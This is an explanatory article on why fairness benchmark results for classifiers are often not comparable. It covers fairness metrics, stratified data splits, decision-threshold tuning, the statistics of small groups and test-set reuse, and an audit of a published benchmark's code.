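# Data splits, stratification and threshold tuning in fairness benchmarks, and why reported results are often not comparable

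## Fairness metrics, data splits and decision thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably will not. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether classifiers treat groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, differently. To compare methods for reducing these differences, they run fairness benchmarks. They train several classifiers on the same public dataset, then measure each one's accuracy and how far its error rates or selection rates differ between groups. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on methods for reducing bias.

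The fairness gap reported in a results table depends on the method, the people in the test data and the decision threshold the researchers chose. Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, explains that learning the scores and choosing the threshold are separate problems. The library sets the threshold at 0.5 by default, and many people never change it.

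### One set of scores, two gaps

Suppose a lender scores ten past applicants from group A and fifteen from group B, and knows which of them repaid. Five people in each group repaid.

| | Repaid (positive label) | Did not repay (negative label) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.42, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.45, and eight scores below 0.40 |

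With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the decisions fall out as follows.

| Threshold 0.5 | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Now the lender lowers the threshold to 0.4 and changes nothing else.

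| Threshold 0.4 | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Three people in group B get a different decision. The gap in true positive rates drops from 0.4 to zero and the gap in selection rates from 0.3 to 0.1, while accuracy rises only from 76% to 80%. If one paper reported the first table and another reported the second, they would seem to describe quite different classifiers.

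### The metrics and the cells behind them

The table of scores has four entries, and each is a label-group cell: all the people who share one true label and one group. Three rates for a group g come out of its two cells:

- selection rate(g) = people in g with a positive decision / all people in g
- true positive rate, TPR(g) = true positives in g / all people in g with a positive label
- false positive rate, FPR(g) = false positives in g / all people in g with a negative label

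The three common fairness metrics compare these rates across groups:

- demographic parity difference = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate
- equal opportunity difference = highest TPR − lowest TPR
- equalized odds difference = the larger of (highest TPR − lowest TPR) and (highest FPR − lowest FPR)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected to demographic parity mainly because it can rule out a perfect classifier. In the lending case, a classifier that made no mistakes would accept half of group A and a third of group B. Its demographic parity difference would be 0.17, while its equalized odds and equal opportunity differences would both be zero.

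The metrics draw on different cells. Equal opportunity uses only the positive cells, so the people who did not repay have no influence on it. Equalized odds uses all the cells, but it takes a rate within each one, so the relative sizes of the cells do not enter. Demographic parity depends on the sizes as well, because

selection rate(g) = base rate(g) × TPR(g) + (1 − base rate(g)) × FPR(g),

where the base rate is the share of the group with a positive label. If a careless split puts too many of group B's repayers in the test set, the demographic parity difference moves even when the classifier's true and false positive rates are exactly what they were.

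With more than two groups, the usual rule is to subtract the lowest group's rate from the highest, as the open-source package Fairlearn does. An example in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* shows how fragile the result can be. For eighteen people in three groups, the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value, because one group has a false positive rate of 1 and another has a rate of 0 that is based on a single person. Some researchers instead merge all the smaller groups into one "minority" group before measuring, which leaves only two groups to compare.

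Some papers use different formulas under the same names. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the TPR gap and the FPR gap, so its equalized odds violation ranges from 0 to 2. For the lender's first table, the sum is 0.5, while taking the larger of the two gaps gives 0.4. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) divides each group's rate by the overall rate and reports the largest deviation from 1. For the same table, this gives a demographic parity violation of 0.56 instead of 0.3. Readers have to check the formulas before comparing numbers from two papers.

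### What the three sets are for

Researchers normally divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the classifier on the training set. They use the validation set to make every remaining choice, including which settings to use, which trained model to keep and where to put the threshold. The test set then gives one estimate of how well the finished classifier performs on people it has never seen. If researchers adjust settings after looking at test results, knowledge of the test set can "leak" into the model, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* puts it, and the score stops measuring performance on new people.

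In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, Cruz and Hardt (2023) split each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. They fitted a thousand models on the training data, used the validation data to set thresholds and pick the most accurate model, and only then computed accuracy and equalized odds violation on the test data. Researchers can also use validation data to select models for both performance and fairness. *FairSplit* (2026) keeps only models that reach at least 95% of an ordinary model's validation performance, then compares the fairness of those models.

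Tuning a threshold requires separate data because the model has already fit its training examples, so its scores look better on them than they will on new data. The scikit-learn documentation warns users never to tune a threshold on the data used to train the classifier. When data are scarce, researchers can replace a fixed validation set with cross-validation, splitting the non-test data into, say, five parts and using each in turn for validation. If a benchmark has only a training set and a test set, and doesn't use cross-validation, it has no suitable data for tuning a threshold.

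### Four ways to divide the data

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) lists four ways to split the data: purely at random, stratified by label, stratified by protected attribute, or stratified by both. A stratified split keeps the chosen categories in the same proportions in every part. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, with 600 in group A (300 positive, 300 negative) and 400 in group B (100 positive, 300 negative), and 20% are set aside as the test set. On average, the test set will contain 20 of group B's positives under any of the four options, but the options differ in how far a single split can stray from 20.

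| Split | What it fixes in the test set of 200 | Standard deviation of the number of group B positives |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing but the total | 3.8 |
| By label | 80 positives, 120 negatives | 3.5 |
| By group | 120 from A, 80 from B | 3.5 |
| By label and group | 60 and 60 from A, 20 and 60 from B | 0 |

Stratifying by label alone is common, and for the smallest cell it does almost nothing here. An unlucky split can still leave 13 people in that cell or put 27 there. Stratifying by group alone has the same weakness. Only the last option fixes every cell, which is why it is the one to prefer when results are to be compared. The procedure is short:

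1. Join each person's label and group into one category. Two groups give four cells, and k groups give 2k.
2. Shuffle the people within each cell, and record the random seed.
3. Cut every shuffled cell in the same ratio, for instance 60/20/20. Group B's 100 positives become 60, 20 and 20.
4. Pool all the first pieces into the training set, all the second pieces into the validation set and all the third pieces into the test set.

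Rounding matters only in very small cells, but it can matter a lot there. For example, a cell of two people cannot be represented in all three sets. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) drew 20 stratified splits of each dataset and found that some splits left an intersectional group (one defined by several attributes, such as young Black women) with nobody in the test set. Stratification protects only the cells used in step 1, not finer subgroups within them. It also doesn't add people, so a rate computed on 20 people stays noisy however carefully they were chosen.

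If a dataset has several records per person, all of a person's records must go in the same split, or the test set will include people whose records were used in training. *False Confidence* (2026), an audit of models that outline the neck vertebrae in medical scans, uses the usual arrangement, a 70/10/20 split by patient, stratified by the protected attributes.

### Where fairness methods need tuning

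Surveys group fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 used preprocessing, 212 used inprocessing and 56 used postprocessing; 70 combined more than one.

Preprocessing methods change the training data and then train an ordinary classifier. A well-known technique called "massaging" flips the labels of training examples close to the decision boundary. Another, learned fair representations, re-encodes each person's features so that they carry less information about the group. The researcher must choose how strongly to alter the data, and needs validation data to check whether that choice worked. The validation and test sets should stay unaltered because they represent the real population.

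Inprocessing methods change the training procedure. Many add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. The exponentiated gradient method instead trains an ordinary learner repeatedly on reweighted examples until it roughly meets a fairness constraint. Inprocessing methods have the most to tune, since settings such as penalty strength are added to the learner's own. Each penalty strength gives a different tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, so a single method produces a curve of results, and researchers have to pick a point on it. Like preprocessing, inprocessing usually produces a score, so they must still choose a decision threshold.

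Postprocessing methods change a trained model's decisions without changing the model. The main example is Hardt and colleagues' proposal to give each group its own threshold. For equal opportunity, the method searches over target true positive rates, finds the threshold that gives each group the target rate, and selects the target whose errors produce the lowest loss. One fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds is harder because the groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Moving a group's threshold traces a curve of possible pairs of rates (its ROC curve), and two groups' curves may not cross at a useful point. The solution is to randomize some decisions. Within a group, people above an upper threshold are accepted, people below a lower one are rejected, and those in between are accepted with a fixed probability. This makes points below a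 group's curve reachable, so the groups can have equal rates, but only at a level set by the group the score predicts worst.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can improve one fairness metric and worsen another. If the lender in the example uses 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, both groups have a selection rate of 0.4 and a true positive rate of 0.8, so demographic parity and equal opportunity hold exactly. But the false positive rates become 0 and 0.2, which raises the equalized odds difference from 0 to 0.2.

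Finding the thresholds requires the joint distribution of score, group and label, which in practice must be estimated from labelled data. Hardt and colleagues set aside the error in that estimate. They reasoned that a binary predictor and two groups involve only eight probabilities, which can be estimated very accurately from samples when groups and labels are "reasonably well balanced". That simplification is fair for theory, but benchmark datasets are often badly unbalanced, and then it matters a great deal which data are used for the estimate. Thresholds fitted on the test set can bring the measured gap on that set close to zero even if the gap would be large for other people.

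### The recurring datasets

Most of this research uses a handful of datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies still commonly rely on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit despite their known faults. Simson, Fabris and colleagues created *FairGround*, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with standardized loading and splitting, to widen the choice. The usage counts below come from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles.

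- Adult (118 articles) has 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey, or 45,222 after the usual removal of incomplete ones, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, showed that this cutoff sat at the 88th percentile of income for Black people and the 89th for women, so the positive cells of exactly the groups of interest are small. Measured gaps change considerably when the cutoff moves.
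- COMPAS (81 articles) covers 7,214 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, 6,172 after common cleaning steps. The label is re-arrest within two years, an imperfect stand-in for reoffending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the news organization ProPublica had kept over 40% too many recidivists when it built the file, which raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Papers that correct the error and papers that do not are working with different base rates.
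- German Credit (35 articles) has 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, 700 good and 300 bad. A 20% test set holds about 60 bad ones, before any division by group. Many papers use sex as the protected attribute, yet UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version, states that sex cannot be recovered, because single men and non-single women share one code.
- The folktables package, which Ding and colleagues built as a successor to Adult, offers five tasks from US census surveys. In the nationwide 2018 data they are income above $50,000 (1,664,500 people), public health insurance (1,138,289), same address as a year earlier (620,937), employment (3,236,107) and a commute over 20 minutes (1,466,648). *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is one recent user. Size removes much of the noise, but fairness results vary widely from state to state, and the address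 task is barely predictable: always guessing the commoner answer is right 73.6% of the time, and a strong model reaches 75.7%.
- CelebA (16 articles) has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, and an official split that keeps every person in one set. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 of the images afresh. The two disagreed on "male" for 23 images and on "attractive" for 377. Benchmarks often predict the second attribute and use the first to define the groups, so the groups are fairly reliable and the labels that decide who counts as a true positive are not.

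## What statistics predicts about small groups and tuning on test data

A test set is a sample, so every rate computed on it has some chance error. For the smaller group in a benchmark, that error can be as large as the gap the researchers are trying to measure. Researchers can use elementary statistics to estimate the size of this error and to predict how much a gap will appear to shrink when they choose a threshold or other setting on the test set.

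### The standard error of a gap

Treat each of the n positives in a group as an independent draw that the classifier accepts with probability p. The share accepted then has variance p(1 − p)/n. Two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ).

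Suppose a test set of 1,000 people includes 120 positives from group A and 20 from group B, and the classifier's true positive rate is really 0.8 in both groups. Then

SE = √( 0.16/120 + 0.16/20 ) = √( 0.0013 + 0.0080 ) ≈ 0.097.

If a classifier has no true gap, the measured gap is roughly normal around zero with this standard error. Its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error, which comes to 7.7 percentage points. The measured gap exceeds 10 points about three times in ten, and 19 points about one time in twenty.

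Almost all of this error comes from group B, so even unlimited positives from group A would only reduce the standard error to 0.089. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the counts, halving it takes four times as many positives in both groups. For a true gap of 5 points to lie two standard errors from zero, the test set would need about 300 positives from B and 1,800 from A.

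Accuracy is far easier to measure because it is calculated from everyone. An accuracy of 90% on the same 1,000 people has a standard error of 0.9 points, about a tenth of the standard error of the gap. A results table that prints both numbers to three decimals hides this difference.

Noise inflates the equalized odds difference more than the equal opportunity difference, because equalized odds takes the larger of two noisy gaps. If the negative cells were as small as the positive ones and the false positive rate was 0.2 in both groups, the average equalized odds difference would be 10.9 points, again with no true gap. The effect is smaller in most datasets because they have more negatives than positives.

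### What stratification changes

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a 20% test set received exactly 20 of group B's 100 positives under a split stratified by label and group. Under a random split, that number had a standard deviation of

√( 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 800/999 ) ≈ 3.8.

Using stratification to fix the number of people in a cell makes the estimated true positive rate only slightly more precise. With a true rate of 0.8, the standard error of group B's rate is 0.089 when the cell has 20 people, 0.111 when it has 13 and 0.077 when it has 27. Random splits produce both smaller and larger cells, and their effects on the average standard error nearly cancel. The average is about 0.091 over random splits, and stratification lowers it to 0.089.

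Fixing the number of positives in each group helps demographic parity more, because demographic parity also depends on the mix of positives and negatives. If group B has a false positive rate of 0.2, the standard error of its selection rate is about 5.2 points when researchers stratify by group alone, and 4.5 when they also fix the number of positives.

Without stratification, a very small cell may have no measurable rate in the test set. In a random 20% test set, a cell of five people has about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of being absent and a 41% chance of having a single member. If the cell is empty, the rate is zero divided by zero, and the software has to drop the group or fill in a value. A stratified split always puts exactly one of the five people in the test set, so the rate exists, but it is always 0 or 1. If the true rate is 0.8 in both groups and the other group is large,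 the measured gap will be about 20 points four times out of five and about 80 points otherwise. A stratified 60/20/20 split also puts one person in the validation set, so anyone tuning group B's threshold there would be tuning it to a single case.

The scikit-learn documentation for *StratifiedKFold* says that stratifying by class label "solves an engineering problem rather than a statistical one". The same is largely true of stratifying by both label and group, which prevents empty cells and lopsided mixtures but does not reduce the error from having few people. This arithmetic covers only noise in the test set. A split also affects training and tuning, and the experiment in which stratification mattered most, by Simson and colleagues, also involved those stages.

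Repeating the split many times helps a little more, up to a limit. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, points out that repetition shows how sensitive a result is to the partition but adds no new patients. Averaging over many splits eventually tests on all 100 of group B's positives, so the standard error of the average can fall from 0.089 to about 0.04, the error for 100 people. More splits will not lower it much further. The standard deviation across splits is a poor guide to this remaining error because the splits all reuse the same 100 people.

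### The largest gap among several groups

When a benchmark subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, chance pushes the highest up and the lowest down, so the difference is too large on average even when a classifier treats all groups alike. For K equal groups, the gap to expect from chance alone is the standard error of one group's rate multiplied by the average difference between the largest and smallest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is 1.13 for K = 2, 2.33 for K = 5, 3.08 for K = 10 and 3.73 for K = 20. The table assumes a true positive rate of 0.8 in every group.

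| Number of groups | Average gap with 50 positives per group | Average gap with 1,000 positives shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 21 points |

In the middle column, the bias grows only because more groups give more chances for an extreme value. In the last column, the groups also get smaller as their number rises, as usually happens when researchers divide one dataset more finely.

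Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested this by simulation. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups, gave the groups true performance levels spaced evenly up to 0.9, and compared the measured disparity with the true one over 1,000 repetitions. They tried six measures of disparity, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance across groups. All six were too high, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model may therefore look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true disparities are the same. Lum and colleagues add that the steady growth depends on the groups being equal in size, because a few very uneven groups can produce more bias than many even ones.

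Their correction works on the variance across groups, for which the bias has an exact formula:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. For example, with 100 groups of 50 people and a true rate of 0.8 in every group, the measured variance averages 0.16/50 = 0.0032. All of this is noise, and the correction subtracts the same amount. Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero.

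Confidence intervals need a second correction. Researchers often compute them by bootstrapping: drawing many new samples from the test set with replacement and recomputing the statistic each time. This resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data, so the variance of a group's rate roughly doubles, from p(1 − p)/n to nearly 2p(1 − p)/n. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both portions. In simulations with 100 groups and equal true rates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance between groups in none of 1,000 repetitions, whether uncorrected or corrected once. With the double correction, they contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the double-corrected intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for the uncorrected ones.

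Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on Adult and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, and people over 85 only 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity for both attributes, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The test set had too few people in some groups to tell whether the rates differed. The correction applies to the variance, so a paper that reports the usual highest-minus-lowest gap cannot simply subtract it.

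Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, test the gap between the highest and lowest group values directly. They resample the test patients 1,000 times and subtract each group's value on the full test set from its value in each resample, which removes any real difference and leaves the noise. The average gap between the highest and lowest of these recentred values is the gap expected by chance, and the p-value is essentially the share of resamples whose recentred gap is at least as large as the observed one. For chest radiographs from one hospital, they measured how well models ranked images with a finding above images without it in each racial group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median gap was 0.060, and the gap expected by chance was 0.046. None of the 117 models had a statistically significant gap on this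 measure.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show that significance tests can mislead when n counts images instead of patients. Many patients had several radiographs, and images of one person are not independent. When the researchers shuffled race among the patients, so that any difference was due to chance, 52% of the gaps in false positive rate were still significant at the 5% level in a test that counted images. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5.2%.

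### A test that adapts to group size

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) treats checking fairness for intersectional groups, which tend to be small, as both a moral and a statistical problem. An auditor can reduce noise by dropping the smallest groups, but this ignores the people who may be worst served. If the auditor keeps those groups and flags any gap above a fixed limit, say 10 points, the audit will raise many false alarms.

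*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* offers a way to keep every group and be honest about the uncertainty. The test compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else:

1. Count the people with positive and negative decisions inside the group and outside it, which gives four counts.
2. If every count is at least 30, compute the standard error from the formula given earlier, using selection rates, and form the usual 95% interval.
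3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian calculation. Start from a flat prior, equivalent to one imaginary person in each of the four categories, and add the real counts. Then draw many plausible sets of probabilities, compute the gap for each, and keep the middle 95%.
4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

The switch is necessary because the ordinary formula breaks down when a small group's measured rate is 0 or 1. The term p(1 − p) becomes zero, so the formula treats the rate as certain even though it comes from very few people. One intersectional group in Adult had two people in the test set, both girls under 18. The ordinary interval for their gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, while the Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. Bootstrapping gave the same false precision, since resampling two people with identical decisions always returns those decisions. For the 1,522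 Black people in the test set, the ordinary and Bayesian intervals agreed to within 0.003.

The choice of 30 as the limit matters little. Across all groups and splits of Adult, the test found 1,097 violations with that limit, and any limit from 10 to 1,000 gave almost the same total. Using the ordinary formula for nearly every group raised the total to 1,159.

Some groups are too small to support any conclusion. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 members, even if the classifier rejects all of them. If the classifier rejects half the population, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the test can detect a disadvantage.

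The researchers retrained the classifier for each of their 20 stratified splits, which set aside a third of the data for testing. For one small COMPAS group, a fixed limit of 10 points would have flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while the new test's result was the same in all of them. But for one large Adult group, the gap stayed under 10 points even though it was clearly different from zero. The new test's result also changed between splits for another Adult group.

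Small group sizes also explain why some intersectional groups, including one in German Credit, were missing from some of these test sets. If the split does not stratify by the group itself, a group of five people will be entirely missing from a one-third test set about 13% of the time. Over 20 splits, the chance that this happens at least once is 94%.

The test uses the same significance level for every group, so false alarms add up when auditors apply it to many groups. An audit of 40 groups with no true gaps would produce about two false alarms at the 5% level. Like the other calculations so far, the test also assumes that nobody looked at the test data while choosing the classifier.

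### Choosing the best of many settings

Suppose researchers try 20 settings of a fairness method, measure each one on the test set, and report the setting with the smallest gap. Suppose also that all 20 have a true gap of 10 points, and that each measured gap has an independent error with the standard error of 0.097 from the first example. The chance that any one setting lands within a point of zero is then

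P( −0.01 < gap < 0.01 ) ≈ 0.048,

or about one in twenty. With 20 settings, the researchers can expect about one such result, and the average smallest gap is 1.0 point. With a single setting, the average measured gap would be 11.5 points, slightly above the truth because chance can turn a small gap around but cannot make its size negative. Five settings bring the average minimum down to 3.5 points and 100 settings to 0.2.

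The winning setting still has a gap of 10 points on new people. The researchers chose it because sampling error happened to cancel its gap in this test set.

Tuning on test data inflates accuracy much less. The measured accuracy of the best of 20 independent settings exceeds its true accuracy by 1.87 standard errors on average, which is under 2 points for the 1,000 people above. Researchers may tolerate the practice because it barely changes accuracy, even though it can make a measured fairness gap disappear.

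An estimate can be unbiased for every model and still be optimistic for the model that someone selects by it. This principle is familiar in statistics, and *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls it selection-induced bias. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, writes it as an inequality, in which the expected value of the highest measured gain is at least as large as the highest expected gain. The difference between the two can grow with the number of candidates. *Model validation in machine learning* stresses that this bias does not require bad intentions, since using one test set to guide repeated decisions is enough to cause it.

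#### When the settings resemble each other

In a real benchmark, the results from the 20 settings are not independent, because researchers evaluate every setting on the same people. If one of group B's positives has an unusual record, most versions of a model will probably reject that person. Such shared errors move all the measured gaps together, so choosing among the settings can exploit only the part of the error that differs between them.

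| Correlation between the errors of any two settings | Average smallest gap among 20 settings with a true gap of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 point |
| 0.5 | 2.4 points |
| 0.9 | 6.5 points |
| 1 | 11.5 points |

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this resemblance for 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Independent errors would have given 62%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. Mania and colleagues proved that such similarity lets researchers evaluate more models before the test scores become unreliable, and they offer it as one reason popular image benchmarks have held up despite years of reuse.

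That reassurance carries over only partly to fairness. For k models chosen without looking at the test data, the standard guarantee allows errors of the order of √(log k / n), where n is the number of test examples. Going from 20 to 400 models multiplies this bound by only 1.4, so n matters much more. It was 50,000 for the image classifiers, but for a group's true positive rate it is the size of one cell, perhaps 20 people. The guarantee is also weaker when researchers choose each new setting after seeing earlier test scores. In the worst case, the error then grows as √(k/n).

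#### When part of the gain is real

The example above gave every setting the same true gap. In practice the gaps differ, so choosing the smallest measured one may also find a setting that is truly better. Suppose the true gaps vary between settings with standard deviation τ, and the errors that differ between settings have standard deviation s. If both are roughly normal, the share of the apparent improvement that survives on new data is

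τ² / (τ² + s²).

With τ = 3 points and s = 9.7 points, about 9% of the improvement is real. With 25 times as many people in each cell, s drops to 1.9 points and the share rises to about 70%.

True gaps do vary between models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained models on small subsets of several datasets and evaluated them on the full population, which removes test-set noise. For many datasets, the models differed much more in their selection rate gaps than in accuracy. So retraining a model and keeping a fairer version can work if the data are good enough to identify it.

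*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on an evaluation set, and measured its gap again on a separate test set. On Adult, the chosen version's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, depending on the model, and it was the smallest of the 100 on the test set 30% to 73% of the time. On German Credit, which has 1,000 records, choosing this way gave no reliable improvement. The chosen version had the smallest gap on the test set between 0.4% and 1.75% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. German Credit also had a very small gap to begin with, so the dataset's size is only part of the explanation.

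Sunaryono found the same pattern outside fairness research, in a common rule for updating models that accepts any change that improves the validation score. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above 2 points. Sunaryono's alternative is to choose a change on two thirds of the data, test it on the remaining third, rotate which third is held out, and accept the change only if the gain is clearly larger than its error. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

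### Thresholds fitted to the test set

Setting a separate threshold for each group on the test set is a more extreme case, because the researcher no longer depends on chance to get a small gap. In the earlier example, group A has 120 positives and group B has 20, so moving a threshold past one positive changes the measured true positive rate by about 0.8 points in A and 5 points in B. If 16 of B's 20 positives are above B's threshold, the researcher can place A's threshold so that 96 of its 120 are above it. Both rates are then 80%, and the equal opportunity difference is exactly zero. Unless several people have identical scores, this works for any classifier, even one that assigns random scores. The randomized thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed can equalize the false positive rates on the test set in the same way.

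A gap of zero obtained this way gives no information about the gap among other people. A threshold that 16 of 20 sampled positives exceed has a true positive rate in the population with a standard deviation of about 9 points, whatever the distribution of scores. For a threshold that 96 of 120 exceed, the standard deviation is just under 4 points. Together, these errors produce a true gap of about 8 points on average. On a fresh test set of the same size, sampling error would increase the average measured gap to about 11 points.

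Fitting the thresholds on a validation set of this size gives the same true gap of about 8 points, because the cells are no larger, but the gap then shows up in the test results. Lotfinia and colleagues followed this order with a single threshold for all groups. They chose the threshold that gave an overall true positive rate of 80% on the validation images, and kept it unchanged when comparing groups on the test images.

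## What published code and papers show about how results were produced

We can use statistics to predict how far small groups and test-set tuning distort a fairness gap, but to find out how often researchers run into these problems, we have to read their code and papers and, where possible, rerun their experiments. The best-documented case is a well-known benchmark whose code a second team later inspected.

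### A benchmark whose results changed with the split

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) compared fairness methods using the same prepared data and the same splits for every method. Earlier researchers had often bundled a method with their own way of preparing the data, which made methods difficult to compare.

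"A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning" tested four fairness methods alongside ordinary classifiers. One method preprocesses the data, adjusting each feature so that its distribution is the same in every group. The other three change the training. One fits a separate model to each group, one adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression, and one limits the covariance between group and decision. The datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS (any re-arrest and violent re-arrest) and Ricci, which contains the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from a US Supreme Court case.

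The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, using two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. They reported "surprising variability" in the fairness measures from one split to the next, which they believed nobody had described before. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the covariance method looked like the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, but its fairness varied so much between splits that they thought it might be a less desirable choice. They concluded that a single split is not enough and recommended reporting results over "a moderate number" of random splits.

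Friedler and colleagues treated this variation as a sign of unstable training, but a new split also changes the test set, so results would vary even if training produced the same classifier every time. They measured fairness mainly by disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the advantaged group's. For example, a fixed classifier might accept 10% of non-white people and 20% of white people in Adult. With about 10,000 people in each test set, 15% of them non-white, the ratio would average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of about 0.03 across splits. The ratio would vary far more on Ricci, where the test set has only 39 people.

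### What the audit found

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of this benchmark and of AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit. They found several faults in the benchmark, whose likely effects differ greatly.

| What the benchmark's code did | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Scored every candidate setting on the test set and returned the best | Tuned fairness methods look better than they would on new people |
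| Handled missing values before splitting the data | No leak in this case, because the code simply deleted incomplete records |
| Split the data without a fixed random seed | No bias, but nobody can recreate the ten splits |
| Tuned the fairness methods but left ordinary classifiers at their default settings | Ordinary classifiers, and the preprocessing method that relies on them, may perform worse than they could |
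| Left numeric features on their original scales | Some classifiers may fail to learn |

The first fault is tuning on the test set. For the preprocessing method, the code tried 21 strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the 21 results had independent errors, picking the most accurate would overstate accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on German Credit and 0.7 on Adult. Neighbouring strengths produce similar classifiers, so the actual overstatement is probably smaller. The code could also pick the setting with the best disparate impact, and the distortion would probably be larger in that case.

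Filling in missing values before the split with an average computed from all the data leaks information from the test set into training. Deleting incomplete records avoids this leak but changes who is in the benchmark. In the Adult dataset, 24% of people with complete records have a high income, compared with 14% of those with incomplete records, and country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people. Schelter and colleagues restored the incomplete records, filled in the missing values using only the training data, and found no significant change in disparate impact over 530 runs.

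Lack of feature scaling mattered more in these tests. On the Ricci dataset, logistic regression without scaling often scored below 50% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Decision trees gave the same results with or without scaling because they don't depend on the scale of the features.

Reading code can reliably show that a fault exists, since anyone can open the same file and check, but it can't show how much the fault changed the results. Measuring the effect of test-set tuning would require repeating the benchmark with a separate validation set and comparing the two sets of results. Schelter and colleagues ran experiments on baseline tuning, scaling and missing values, but not on test-set tuning, so their audit doesn't show how much the most serious fault changed the results.

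Test-set tuning is also a poor explanation for the variation between splits. If the code picks the setting with the fairest result on each test set, it moves all ten results closer to perfect fairness, which should make them more alike. Schelter and colleagues suspected that the untuned baselines caused the variation.

### Did untuned baselines cause the variation?

Their experiment used German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute. For each of 16 random seeds, they split the data at random into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data. They trained logistic regression and decision trees with both default and tuned settings. For tuning, they used five-fold cross-validation on the training data to compare 12 combinations of settings for logistic regression and 72 for the trees. They combined these classifiers with two postprocessing methods and two preprocessing methods, one of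 which was the feature-adjusting method from the original benchmark. They scored all 1,344 resulting runs on the test set.

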